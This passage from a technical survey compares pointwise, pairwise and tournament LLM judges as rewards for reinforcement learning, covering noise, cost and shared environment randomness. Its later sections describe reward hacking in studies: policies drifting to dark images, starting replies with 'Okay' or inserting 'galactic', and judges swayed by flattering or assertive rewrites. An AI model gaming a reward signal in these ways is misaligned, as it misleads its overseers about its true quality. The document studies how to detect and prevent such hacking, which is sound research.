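ArenaRL beats GRPO on Open-DeepResearch even on the final answer, the part of a rollout that GRPO's judge saw. Its lead averages 37 points over the four criteria for the final answer and 42 over the three for the research process, which GRPO's judge never saw. ArenaRL also did better on three writing benchmarks where a model scores the text, averaging 80.3 points to GRPO's 73.6.

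A later Alibaba paper helps to separate the causes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, added two methods whose judges compare rollouts but read only the final answers, as GRPO's judge does. One is BRPO, the method that uses a random sibling as a temporary anchor. The other, Pref-GRPO, compares all pairs and uses the win rate as the reward. All four rows below started from a model fine-tuned on the same example rollouts:

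| Method | What the judge read | Open-Travel (%) | Open-DeepResearch (%) | Valid research answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Answers, one at a time | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 |
| BRPO | Answers, against a random sibling | 25.8 | 40.1 | 88 |
| Pref-GRPO | Answers, all pairs | 32.2 | 47.3 | 96 |
| ArenaRL | Whole rollouts, seeded knockout | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 |

Switching from separate scores to comparisons doubled the win rate on Open-Travel, even though the judge still read only the answers. That is much better evidence that comparison helps than the gap between GRPO and ArenaRL. The remaining ten-point gap between Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL probably comes from letting the judge read the whole rollout, since a knockout makes fewer comparisons than all pairs. But the evaluation was pairwise throughout, and the pointwise judge gave an overall score, so the table doesn't show how well a detailed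 rubric for each request would have done.

### What the methods cost in practice

The ArenaFlow paper also gives the costs on Open-Travel for eight groups of 16 rollouts. ArenaFlow itself is an extension of ArenaRL:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pointwise | 128 | 0.29 | 57 min |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | 960 | 3.87 | 2 h 2 min |
| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | 240 | 1.52 | 1 h 16 min |
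| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 | 1 h 22 min |

The call counts follow the formulas, with 120 pairs or 30 knockout matches per group. They work out to one call per match, but judging both orders would take 480 calls for ArenaRL. Either this run used a single order, or the table counts both readings as one call.

The token counts make GRPO and Pref-GRPO look more efficient than they would in an equal comparison, because their judges skipped the reasoning and the tool calls. ArenaRL's judge used about 6,300 tokens per call. At that rate, comparing all pairs would have taken about 6.1 million tokens, four times as many as the knockout.

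Pref-GRPO made 7.5 times as many judge calls as GRPO, but training took only about twice as long. Generating the rollouts and updating the policy take the same time whatever the reward, and some judge calls can run in parallel. For groups of 16, the knockout therefore saved 46 minutes out of 122, which is useful but proportionally much smaller than the reduction in judge calls.

### Passing the ranking down to steps

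Even with a tournament, GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout. If the winning Lisbon plan includes a clever hotel search and three pointless map queries, the policy learns to repeat all four. ArenaFlow tries to identify the steps that contributed most to each win by having its judge name them, which the judge can do in the same call as the comparison.

A step gets more credit if it helped to win a later round, because the opponents there were stronger. In a tournament with D rounds, the weight of round m is

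$$\omega_m \;=\; \frac{e^{\eta m/D}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e^{\eta j/D}}$$

where η sets how much more the later rounds count. ArenaFlow adds up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named a step and divides by the highest total in that rollout, which gives each step k a credit $g_i^k$ between 0 and 1. The step's advantage is then

$$A_i^k \;=\; A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

For example, suppose a plan wins all three rounds in a group of eight, and η is 1. The rounds have weights of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. The judge names the hotel search as decisive in the first round and the final, and the flight search in the semi-final. The hotel search totals 0.68 and the flight search 0.32, and dividing both by 0.68 gives credits of 1 and 0.47. The plan's advantage is +1.53, so the hotel search gets +3.06, the flight search +2.25 and every other step +1.53.

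The pointless map queries still get +1.53, so the policy learns to repeat them too, though less strongly than the good steps. Plans in the lower half of the ranking have negative advantages, which the formula leaves unchanged, so good steps in those plans still get no credit.

To check whether the judge picks sensible steps, the team asked three annotators to mark the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The annotators' majority view matched 82% of the steps the judge named, and the judge found 77% of the steps the annotators had marked.

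ArenaFlow also keeps a library of skills. The judge records reusable strategies from each match, such as checking that a hotel is within a kilometre of the next day's first sight. Another call merges the strategies from the champion's matches into one entry. When a similar request arrives, ArenaFlow adds three skills from the library to the policy's instructions, chosen for their similarity to the request and for how often the judge has credited them with helping to win. It drops skills that repeatedly fail to help.

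The team trained both ArenaFlow and ArenaRL without fine-tuning on example rollouts, which lowered ArenaRL's results from 41.8% to 35.9% on Open-Travel and from 64.3% to 54.7% on Open-DeepResearch. ArenaFlow reached 55.4% and 69.1% on the same two benchmarks. On Deep Research Bench, which neither model had trained on, ArenaFlow scored 43.2 and ArenaRL scored 37.6.

Most of the gain comes from the skill library. Removing it lowered ArenaFlow's win rate on Open-Travel to 41.2%, while removing the step credit lowered it to 48.6%. Weighting every round equally lowered the win rate by 4.3 points, which suggests that much of the benefit of step credit comes from giving later rounds more weight. But with 250 test requests, that drop is also small enough to be partly luck.

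## Whether comparison makes the reward less noisy

A judge that scores the same Lisbon plan twice may give it 0.7 the first time and 0.6 the second. ArenaRL partly attributes the poor results of pointwise scoring to such noise. Whether comparing the plans removes the noise depends on its source.

### What cancels and what doesn't

We can write the score that the judge gives rollout i as

$$s_i \;=\; q_i + a + c_i + e_i$$

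where $q_i$ is the rollout's true quality and the other three terms are errors. The error a is the same for every rollout of the scenario. For example, a judge that thinks 1,200 euros is a lavish budget for Lisbon might mark every plan down by the same amount. The term $c_i$ is how strict the judge happens to be in the call in which it scores rollout i. Finally, $e_i$ is an error about that rollout alone, as when the judge overlooks the stairs in the third plan.

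Subtracting the group mean removes a, even if the judge scored every rollout in a separate call. This error can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, two models gave the same essays scores that differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, though both correlated equally well with human scores. A constant difference like this doesn't matter to GRPO as long as the same judge scores the whole group. But upgrading a judge to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 13% of the scale. If each version scored half of a group, the advantages would partly reflect which version scored which rollout.

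The judge's strictness cancels only if one call scores all the rollouts. The difference between two scores is

$$s_i - s_j \;=\; (q_i - q_j) + (c_i - c_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$. In a joint call, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the same number and drop out. The variance of the error in the difference is therefore

$$\text{separate calls: } 2\sigma_c^2 + 2\sigma_e^2 \qquad\qquad \text{joint call: } 2\sigma_e^2$$

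With $\sigma_c$ = 0.10 and $\sigma_e$ = 0.05, the variance is 0.025 for separate calls and 0.005 for a joint call, which gives standard deviations of about 0.158 and 0.071. If the errors are normally distributed and one Lisbon plan is truly 0.1 better than another, separate calls put them in the wrong order 26% of the time, compared with 8% for a joint call.

Averaging five separate calls per rollout would also reduce the variance from 0.025 to 0.005, the same as one joint call, if the judge's errors are independent across calls. If the judge overlooks the stairs every time, neither averaging nor a joint call removes that error. *LLM Judges as Raters* concludes that averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but not more accurate.

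A joint call could also increase the errors about individual rollouts, because the judge has more to read and may mix the plans up. In this example, $\sigma_e$ could rise from 0.05 to 0.112 before the joint call became the noisier option. If the judge's strictness hardly varied between calls ($\sigma_c$ = 0.02), a rise to 0.054 would be enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several findings that models judge more reliably when they see several items together. However, it also reports a failure when a model marked the first mistake in each of several solutions in one pass, and attributes this to the model learning from the marks already in its context.

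### Measuring the errors

The values 0.10 and 0.05 are only illustrative, and real judges may not follow the formula. To test it, a developer could have a judge score the same group many times, both in separate calls and in joint calls with the rollouts in a different order each time. The developer would then check whether the difference between two rollouts' scores varies less across repeated joint calls than across repeated separate calls.

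A developer can't distinguish strictness from errors about individual rollouts using separate calls alone, because each call contains only one rollout. In joint calls, a change in strictness moves the whole group's scores together. With the illustrative values, the scores of two rollouts would have a correlation of 0.8 across repeated joint calls. Repeating calls doesn't reveal an error that recurs in every call, so the developer would also need some rollouts of known quality.

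Most published measurements of judge noise come from repeated, separate calls to the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one rating in five differed from the score the judge gave the same response most often. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions. Each model scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10 and compared every pair 50 times in random order.

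When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the noise were normal and equally large for every question, single scores would put answers this close in the wrong order 34% to 41% of the time. The pairwise verdicts differed from the majority verdict only 13.6% of the time.

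That is what we would expect if comparing two answers in one call removes the variation in strictness. Yagubyan instead concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that barely exist, because the average scores were nearly equal. But both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scale may have left little room for a real difference. Human judgements of the same pairs would help decide between these explanations.

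Judges also differ greatly in how much they vary between calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from their output. The variance in their repeated verdicts ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a pilot with 20 responses, described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the judge's scores didn't change between runs. Scoring rollouts in a joint call can't reduce random variation in strictness if the judge has none, though such a judge could still apply a different standard to each rollout and repeat those differences on every run.

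A technical fault can make a noisy judge look consistent. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned an identical stored reply instead of a new judgement.

Anand also measured how much judges disagree about which AI systems are better. When nine judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, the variance due to this disagreement was two-thirds as large as the variance due to the systems. In a smaller experiment with pairwise comparisons, it was about 1% as large, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first.

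Other changes helped too. With only the six current judges, the figure for pointwise scoring was between 8% and 25%, depending on the questions. With a fixed panel of eight judges, it fell from about 60% to 25% when Anand switched to MT-Bench's prompt, which has a 1–10 scale and includes reference answers for some questions. These figures also concern whole systems, which are usually easier to tell apart than rollouts of one policy.

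*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests a compromise in which the judge scores each of four candidates in a separate call, but every prompt includes the same example answer and the score the judge gave it beforehand. This is meant to keep the judge's scale consistent across calls without having it read all the candidates together.

### A direct comparison of the three forms

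*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a March 2026 paper from Meta, tested pointwise, pairwise and listwise rewards on the same policy. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with eight rollouts per prompt. The judge was the same model without the extra training. It reasoned about the rollouts in front of it and then gave each a score. The team tried four ways of presenting the rollouts:

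- **Pointwise.** The judge scores each rollout alone, which takes eight calls.
- **Pivot.** The judge scores one random rollout, the pivot, beside each of the others in both orders, which takes 14 calls. The pivot's reward comes from all 14 calls and each of the others' from two.
- **All pairs.** The judge scores every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls. A rollout's reward is its average score over 14 calls.
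- **Triplets.** The judge scores three rollouts at a time, and a group of eight contains 56 different sets of three. This is the listwise version, so the judge never read the whole group at once.

GPT-4o evaluated the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4.1 evaluated them on ArenaHard 2.0. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| Reward | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
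|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Triplets | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs beat pointwise scoring on every measure. The pivot scheme did slightly better than pointwise scoring on three measures but 3.4 points worse on uncorrected AlpacaEval. Triplets did best on the hard prompts but worse than all pairs on everything else. The paper's margins of error are a little under one point for the hard prompts and around 1.5 points for creative writing, so several of these gaps could be due to chance.

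The error model suggests why the pivot scheme helped so little. If the trainer averages the judge's raw scores, the strictness of each call remains in them. Two rollouts that the judge compared with the pivot were never in the same call, so their difference in strictness doesn't cancel. With the same illustrative values and fresh errors in every call, the standard deviation of the error in a difference would be:

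| Scheme for eight rollouts | Judge calls | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 0.158 |
| Pivot, both orders | 14 | 0.112 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 0.040 |
| Triplets, one order | 56 | 0.030 |
| Pointwise, 14 calls per rollout | 112 | 0.042 |
| All eight in one call | 1 | 0.071 |

In this calculation, the pivot scheme is exactly as noisy as scoring each rollout twice on its own. Comparing all pairs is only slightly better than scoring each rollout 14 times on its own, which requires the judge to read the same number of rollouts. Two rollouts share only two of their 14 calls, so nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging. Subtracting the opponent's score within each call would make better use of the comparison, reducing the error to 0.071 for the pivot scheme and, on the same scale of quality, to 0.025 for all pairs.

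The calculation leaves out any help the judge gets from having something to compare a rollout with. The order it gives for the four trained versions matches their results on the hard prompts (5.3, 6.3, 8.5 and 10.1) but not on the other measures. A run with pointwise scores averaged over many calls would have shown whether the improvement came from comparison or repetition. Majority voting brought only small and uneven gains in the RRC experiments, so repetition doesn't always help much.

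For maths and physics, the team used a pointwise judge. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further on 18,774 of the policy's own answers, which a larger model had labelled right or wrong. The policy's average on five maths competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4% with this judge, but only to 36.1% with the best conventional reward model. These runs had no comparative judge, so they show that pointwise scoring can work well here, but not whether it works better than comparative scoring. An answer is either right or wrong, which probably leaves less room for the judge's strictness to vary than a scale from 0 to 10.

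A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Giving the judge the reference answers made it about 10 percentage points more accurate on a validation set, but the policy trained with that judge averaged 43.2%, about the same as when the judge didn't have the answers.

### Luck in the environment

Some of the noise arises before the judge reads anything, as when a hotel search times out in only one rollout. Sakib gave all the rollouts in a group the same random faults through a shared *schedule*, which determines which tool calls fail, which searches return out-of-date information and whether the grader wrongly marks a success as a failure. Each group gets a new schedule, and the policy still samples its actions independently in each rollout.

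Using the same random seed for every rollout isn't enough to give them the same random events. A simulator usually takes its random numbers from one sequence, so a single extra tool call in one rollout shifts every number after it. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein solve this in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) by computing each random number from a label for the event. In Sakib's version, the label contains the tool, the record it concerns and how many times the agent has already made that call. If two rollouts both look up order 17 for the first time, they get the same random number, whatever each did before. Rewording a search doesn't change the label, so an agent can't escape a fault that way.

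The effect on the rewards follows the same algebra as a judge's strictness. Let $\sigma_{\text{env}}^2$ be the part of the reward's variance that the schedule explains and $\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$ the rest. The variance of the difference between two rewards is then

$$\text{separate schedules: } 2\sigma_{\text{env}}^2 + 2\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{shared schedule: } 2\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$$

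*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that sharing random numbers generally reduces variance only when the results obtained with the same numbers are positively correlated. Here, the rewards of rollouts from one policy can't be negatively correlated, so a shared schedule never makes the difference between those rewards noisier. In Sakib's experiment with tool faults, the schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards at the start of training and 44% to 53% at the end.

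### When sharing the luck makes the update noisier

What matters for training is the noise in the policy update, and a less noisy difference between rewards doesn't guarantee a less noisy update. Sakib analyses the usual estimator with the group mean as baseline,

$$g \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\, S_i$$

where $R_i$ is the observed reward and $S_i$ is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Sharing the schedule leaves the average of this update unchanged, because the policy's choices are still independent once the schedule is fixed, though again only without the division by the standard deviation.

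Suppose that the only noise is a grader that turns a true success into a failure with probability q. Sharing the grader's luck means that it either grades every success in the group correctly or fails them all. Sakib proves that this reduces the total variance of the update exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_0\rVert^2 \;<\; \frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i\,\lVert S_i - \bar S\rVert^2$$

where $g_0$ is the update without grading errors, $r_i$ is 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_i$. The left side is large when failing the whole group would throw away a large and useful update. The right side is large when the successful rollouts point in very different directions, so that wrongly failing one of them pushes the policy somewhere unhelpful.

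In a group where every rollout succeeded, $g_0$ is zero, so sharing can't increase the variance. If the rollouts' directions are all at right angles to each other and equally long, sharing reduces the noise in any group with at least two successes and makes no difference in groups with fewer.

But sharing grading errors can also make the update noisier. Suppose the policy that chose equally between the train and the plane now succeeds only by train, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of successes. If four of eight rollouts choose the train, the correct update is 0.25, and each train rollout contributes 0.0625. When the four share a grading error, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the update is then zero. When their errors are separate, each mistake removes only a quarter of the update. The standard deviation of the update is 0.075 with shared errors and 0.0375 with separate ones.

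Over all possible groups of eight, sharing reduces the variance of the difference between rewards by 9% but increases the variance of the update 2.2-fold. The four train rollouts all push the policy in the same direction, so averaging greatly reduces the noise from their separate errors.

A judge's strictness in a joint call can't cause this problem. It shifts every score by the same amount, which preserves the differences between the rollouts, whereas the shared grading error erases them.

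### What happened in training

Language-model rollouts are long and varied, so their directions should differ much more than in the two-plan example. Sakib checked this by measuring updates at eight stages of training on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, trained to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. The left side of the condition was 19% to 27% of the right, so sharing should clearly reduce the noise. The variance of the update did fall, by 21% to 30% with grading errors and by 40% to 63% with tool faults.

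In the tool-fault measurements, the average update was also a quarter to a half smaller with shared schedules, although in theory the two averages should be equal. Sakib doesn't assume that the difference is only sampling error. But noise alone would produce an average nearly as large as the one measured over the 128 shared-schedule groups, so the difference probably isn't a real loss of signal. When he normalised the advantages, as the training runs did, and applied the trainer's importance weights, sharing schedules reduced the variance in 15 of 16 measurements.

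For the training runs, 25% of tool calls were subject to faults in one experiment, and the grader wrongly failed 10% of successes in the other. Each run had 100 steps with 24 groups of eight. The table gives true success rates in per cent, averaged over three pairs of runs. The rows for tool faults test the agent with faults present, and the rows for grading errors test it without any:

| Noise in training | When measured | Shared schedule | Separate schedules | Difference in each pair of runs |
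|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Average during training | 62.9 | 59.2 | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 |
| Tool faults | After training | 66.8 | 61.8 | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 |
| Grading errors | Average during training | 86.4 | 86.2 | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Grading errors | After training | 89.4 | 88.0 | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |

Before the main runs, Sakib registered that he would count sharing as a success if it raised average performance during training by at least 3 points and did so in all three pairs. With tool faults, the average gain was 3.7 points, but one pair showed a small loss. With grading errors, there was almost no gain. The agents that shared schedules also did 2.3 points better on two types of fault that were absent from training, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

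The result for grading errors is surprising because sharing the errors removed many false differences in reward. Among groups in which every rollout had succeeded, 56% still showed a difference in reward when errors were separate, compared with none when errors were shared. But even the agents trained with separate errors ended only 1.9 points below agents trained without any noise, so sharing had little lost performance to recover. Wrongly failing one success in ten may not harm this kind of training much.

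Sharing schedules also has drawbacks. With tool faults, all rollouts received the same reward in 52% to 54% of the shared-schedule groups, which left those groups with no training signal, compared with about 13% of the other groups. Many of the reward differences in the other groups were due to luck, so it isn't clear how much useful signal the trainer lost. The policy also trains on only 24 schedules per step instead of 192, which could leave it less prepared for unusual faults.

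Three pairs of runs are too few to tell whether a difference this small is real. When Sakib repeated one of the grading-error runs on a different type of processor, average performance during training changed from 85.2% to 90.2%, a bigger change than the average difference between shared and separate schedules in either experiment. The method also requires control over the environment's randomness. A trainer can make a simulated hotel search fail in the same way for all eight rollouts, but can't do that with a live website.

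## Whether comparative judges are more biased or easier to exploit

A judge's random errors do limited harm because they largely cancel over many updates, but a bias favours the same feature every time, so the policy can learn to produce that feature. Suppose a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge adds 0.02 to any Lisbon plan written in a confident tone. In a group of eight with four confident plans, chance typically shifts the gap in average score between the confident plans and the others by about 0.07, which hides the bias. Over 1,000 such groups, chance shifts the average gap by only about 0.002, about a ninth of the bias. The policy then learns to sound confident whether or not its plans improve. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

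### Pref-GRPO and the dark images

The clearest evidence that comparison resists reward hacking comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using eight images per prompt. When the reward came from UnifiedReward, a model that rates each image alone, scores rose steadily but the images gradually became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, another pointwise scorer, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

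The team then had a model compare every pair of images in the group and used each image's win rate as its reward. The images kept the original model's look. But the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was a different model from the pointwise scorer, UnifiedReward, so the improvement might have come from a better judge rather than from pairwise comparison. To test this, the team trained another policy on UnifiedReward's scores converted into win rates, counting each image as a winner over every image with a lower score.

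UniGenBench, the team's benchmark, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image for specific details. GenEval tests whether the objects, colours and positions match the prompt, and PickScore predicts which images people would prefer:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
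| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Converting the scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift to dark images, even though the reward model was the same, so the form of the reward seems to matter. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points by which the pairwise judge beat the raw scores on UniGenBench. Even that gain may be partly noise, since the team reports two scores for the untrained model, 61.30 and 60.97. The evidence for the reduced drift is a set of sample images. PickScore rated the policy with the darkening images above the original model, so its ratings evidently didn't reflect the problem.

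Random errors did little harm in another of the team's experiments. Reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random during training lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9.

### Why win rates might help

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to what they call an *illusory advantage*. A pointwise scorer gives similar images nearly the same score, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial gaps. Training then reinforces whatever caused those gaps, such as the scorer's slight bias toward dark pictures. Win rates are spread between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is much larger.

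This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. Suppose four images get these scores, and the scorer prefers darker ones:

| Image | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 3.10 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Second lightest | 3.11 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Second darkest | 3.12 | −0.32 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
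| Darkest | 3.20 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

The win rates weaken the push towards the darkest image, but they also reinforce the second darkest. The order hasn't changed, so the policy still learns that darker is better. Win rates more plausibly help because an image gains nothing more once it ranks first, which reduces the reward for exaggerating a feature that raises its score. If the scores had been evenly spaced, converting them to win rates would have changed nothing.

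### Does it carry over to text?

The results for writing are similar. Turning scores into ranks helped Niu and colleagues' policy only a little, and most of the improvement came with a new judge. But they measured quality at the end of training, so their results don't show whether ranks slowed reward hacking.

Pref-GRPO's gain on travel planning in the ArenaFlow experiments is harder to interpret because the evaluation was also pairwise. If the training judge and the evaluators shared a bias, a policy that exploited it would have appeared to improve.

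Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent reward hacking in text, which suggests that the division isn't the main cause. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories, with 16 rollouts per prompt. A conventional reward model scored each reply alone.

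The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the results on separate benchmarks improved at first and then declined. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never read. The share of reasoning texts naming the online forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

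### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their scores and whether each had a positive or negative advantage. It then writes a penalty for an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour, provided the habit appears in at least two groups. A smaller judge checks every new rollout against the list of active penalties, and the reward becomes

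$$r(x,y) \;=\; r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the rollout shows habit j and 0 if not. If a reply that starts with "Okay" scores 1.2 and another scores 0.9, one penalty reduces the first to 0.7 and reverses their order. (If every reply in the group starts with "Okay", the penalty cancels.) When a penalty no longer applies to any sampled rollout, the method removes it from the list.

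Opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies do it. A judge reading a single reply can't detect that pattern, which is why reading rollouts from many scenarios matters.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
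| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained with penalties did better on the benchmarks but got lower scores from the reward model. The counselling results followed the same pattern when a different model, Kimi K3, graded the conversations.

Correcting the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on about 15,000 new preference pairs made from the rollouts, each pairing a good reply that triggered no penalty with one that did. The new policy soon hacked the retrained model too, mostly in new ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as a general risk, in which correcting one bias shifts training pressure to another. It also cites an experiment in which two corrections for length made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where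 people preferred the longer answer.

These experiments had no comparative judge. They show that scoring rollouts separately doesn't prevent reward hacking, but not whether comparing them would.

### How judges react to distracting features

Studies of the judges themselves mostly find that comparison makes superficial features more influential. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and judged the pair again. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often the rewritten answer overtook the other, in per cent:

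| Change to the losing answer | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0 | 35.5 |
| More elaborate | 9.3 | 35.2 |
| More flattering | 9.7 | 34.9 |

The largest judges were about as easy to distract as the smallest. The team judged every pair in both orders, so order effects can't explain the gap. Some close verdicts might have changed after any rewrite, but that would apply to both methods.

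In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, which a program could check, but one had a distracting style. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. Separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, but the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though their instructions allowed ties. When two answers are equally good, style may be the only difference a comparative judge can act on.

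This matters for training because rollouts from one policy are often close in quality. Suppose four Lisbon plans are equally good and two sound confident. If a pairwise judge always prefers a confident plan to a plain one and calls the other pairs ties, the win rates are 0.83 for the confident plans and 0.17 for the others. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, which push the policy at full strength towards a confident tone. If a judge scored the plans separately and gave all four the same score, there would be no update.

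But pointwise scoring is safe here only if the scores are exactly equal. If the judge gives the confident plans 0.80 and the plain ones 0.79, dividing by the standard deviation again gives +1 and −1. The judge's tendency to give equal scores partly explains why it is hard to distract, but when the rollouts really do differ, it also produces the ties that ArenaRL criticizes.

### Tricky pairs and ordinary pairs

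An earlier study had already found that the better method depends on the kind of pair. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't follow the instructions. The table gives agreement with human preferences in per cent:

| Judge | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, separate scores | Ordinary, pairwise |
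|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring answers separately worked better on the adversarial pairs, and comparing them worked better on the ordinary pairs, though tied scores probably account for part of the second difference. The gap on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points to 2 as the judges improved. All four judges are old models, so the gap may have disappeared with current ones. Still, a fixed set of tricky answers is an easier test than training, in which the policy keeps finding new weaknesses in the judge.

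In 64 of 100 mistaken verdicts that the team examined by hand, the pairwise judges accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses but still chose it.

The team therefore proposed PREPAIR, in which the judge writes an analysis of each answer separately and then reads both analyses before comparing the answers. This raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 77.7% to 80.9% for GPT-4, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, it made little difference to GPT-4o and lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2.6 points. Because the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer, comparing all pairs in a group of eight would take eight calls on top of the usual 28.

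### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Conversely, judges sometimes pick the better response but give a poor reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On maths problems, correct answers rarely came with bad reasoning.

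A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, whereas a guess at a maths problem is much less likely to be right because there are many possible wrong answers. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts therefore also reinforces bad reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck. A judge that picks the right Lisbon plan because it has more headings will get many pairs right, but its verdicts will become less reliable once a policy learns to add headings.

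These percentages depend on how the team defined a flaw. Another language model checked whether the judge's main points matched the annotator's, so a sound criticism the annotator hadn't thought of could count as flawed. The most accurate version of this check agreed with the team's hand labels on about 94% of 49 examples.

Giving the judge an extra reward when its critique matched the human one made its verdicts more accurate than rewarding correct verdicts alone. Judges that score responses one at a time could also learn from lucky guesses. The training reward for IRPM's judge, for example, depends only on whether it scored the preferred response higher.

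### Order effects and cycles

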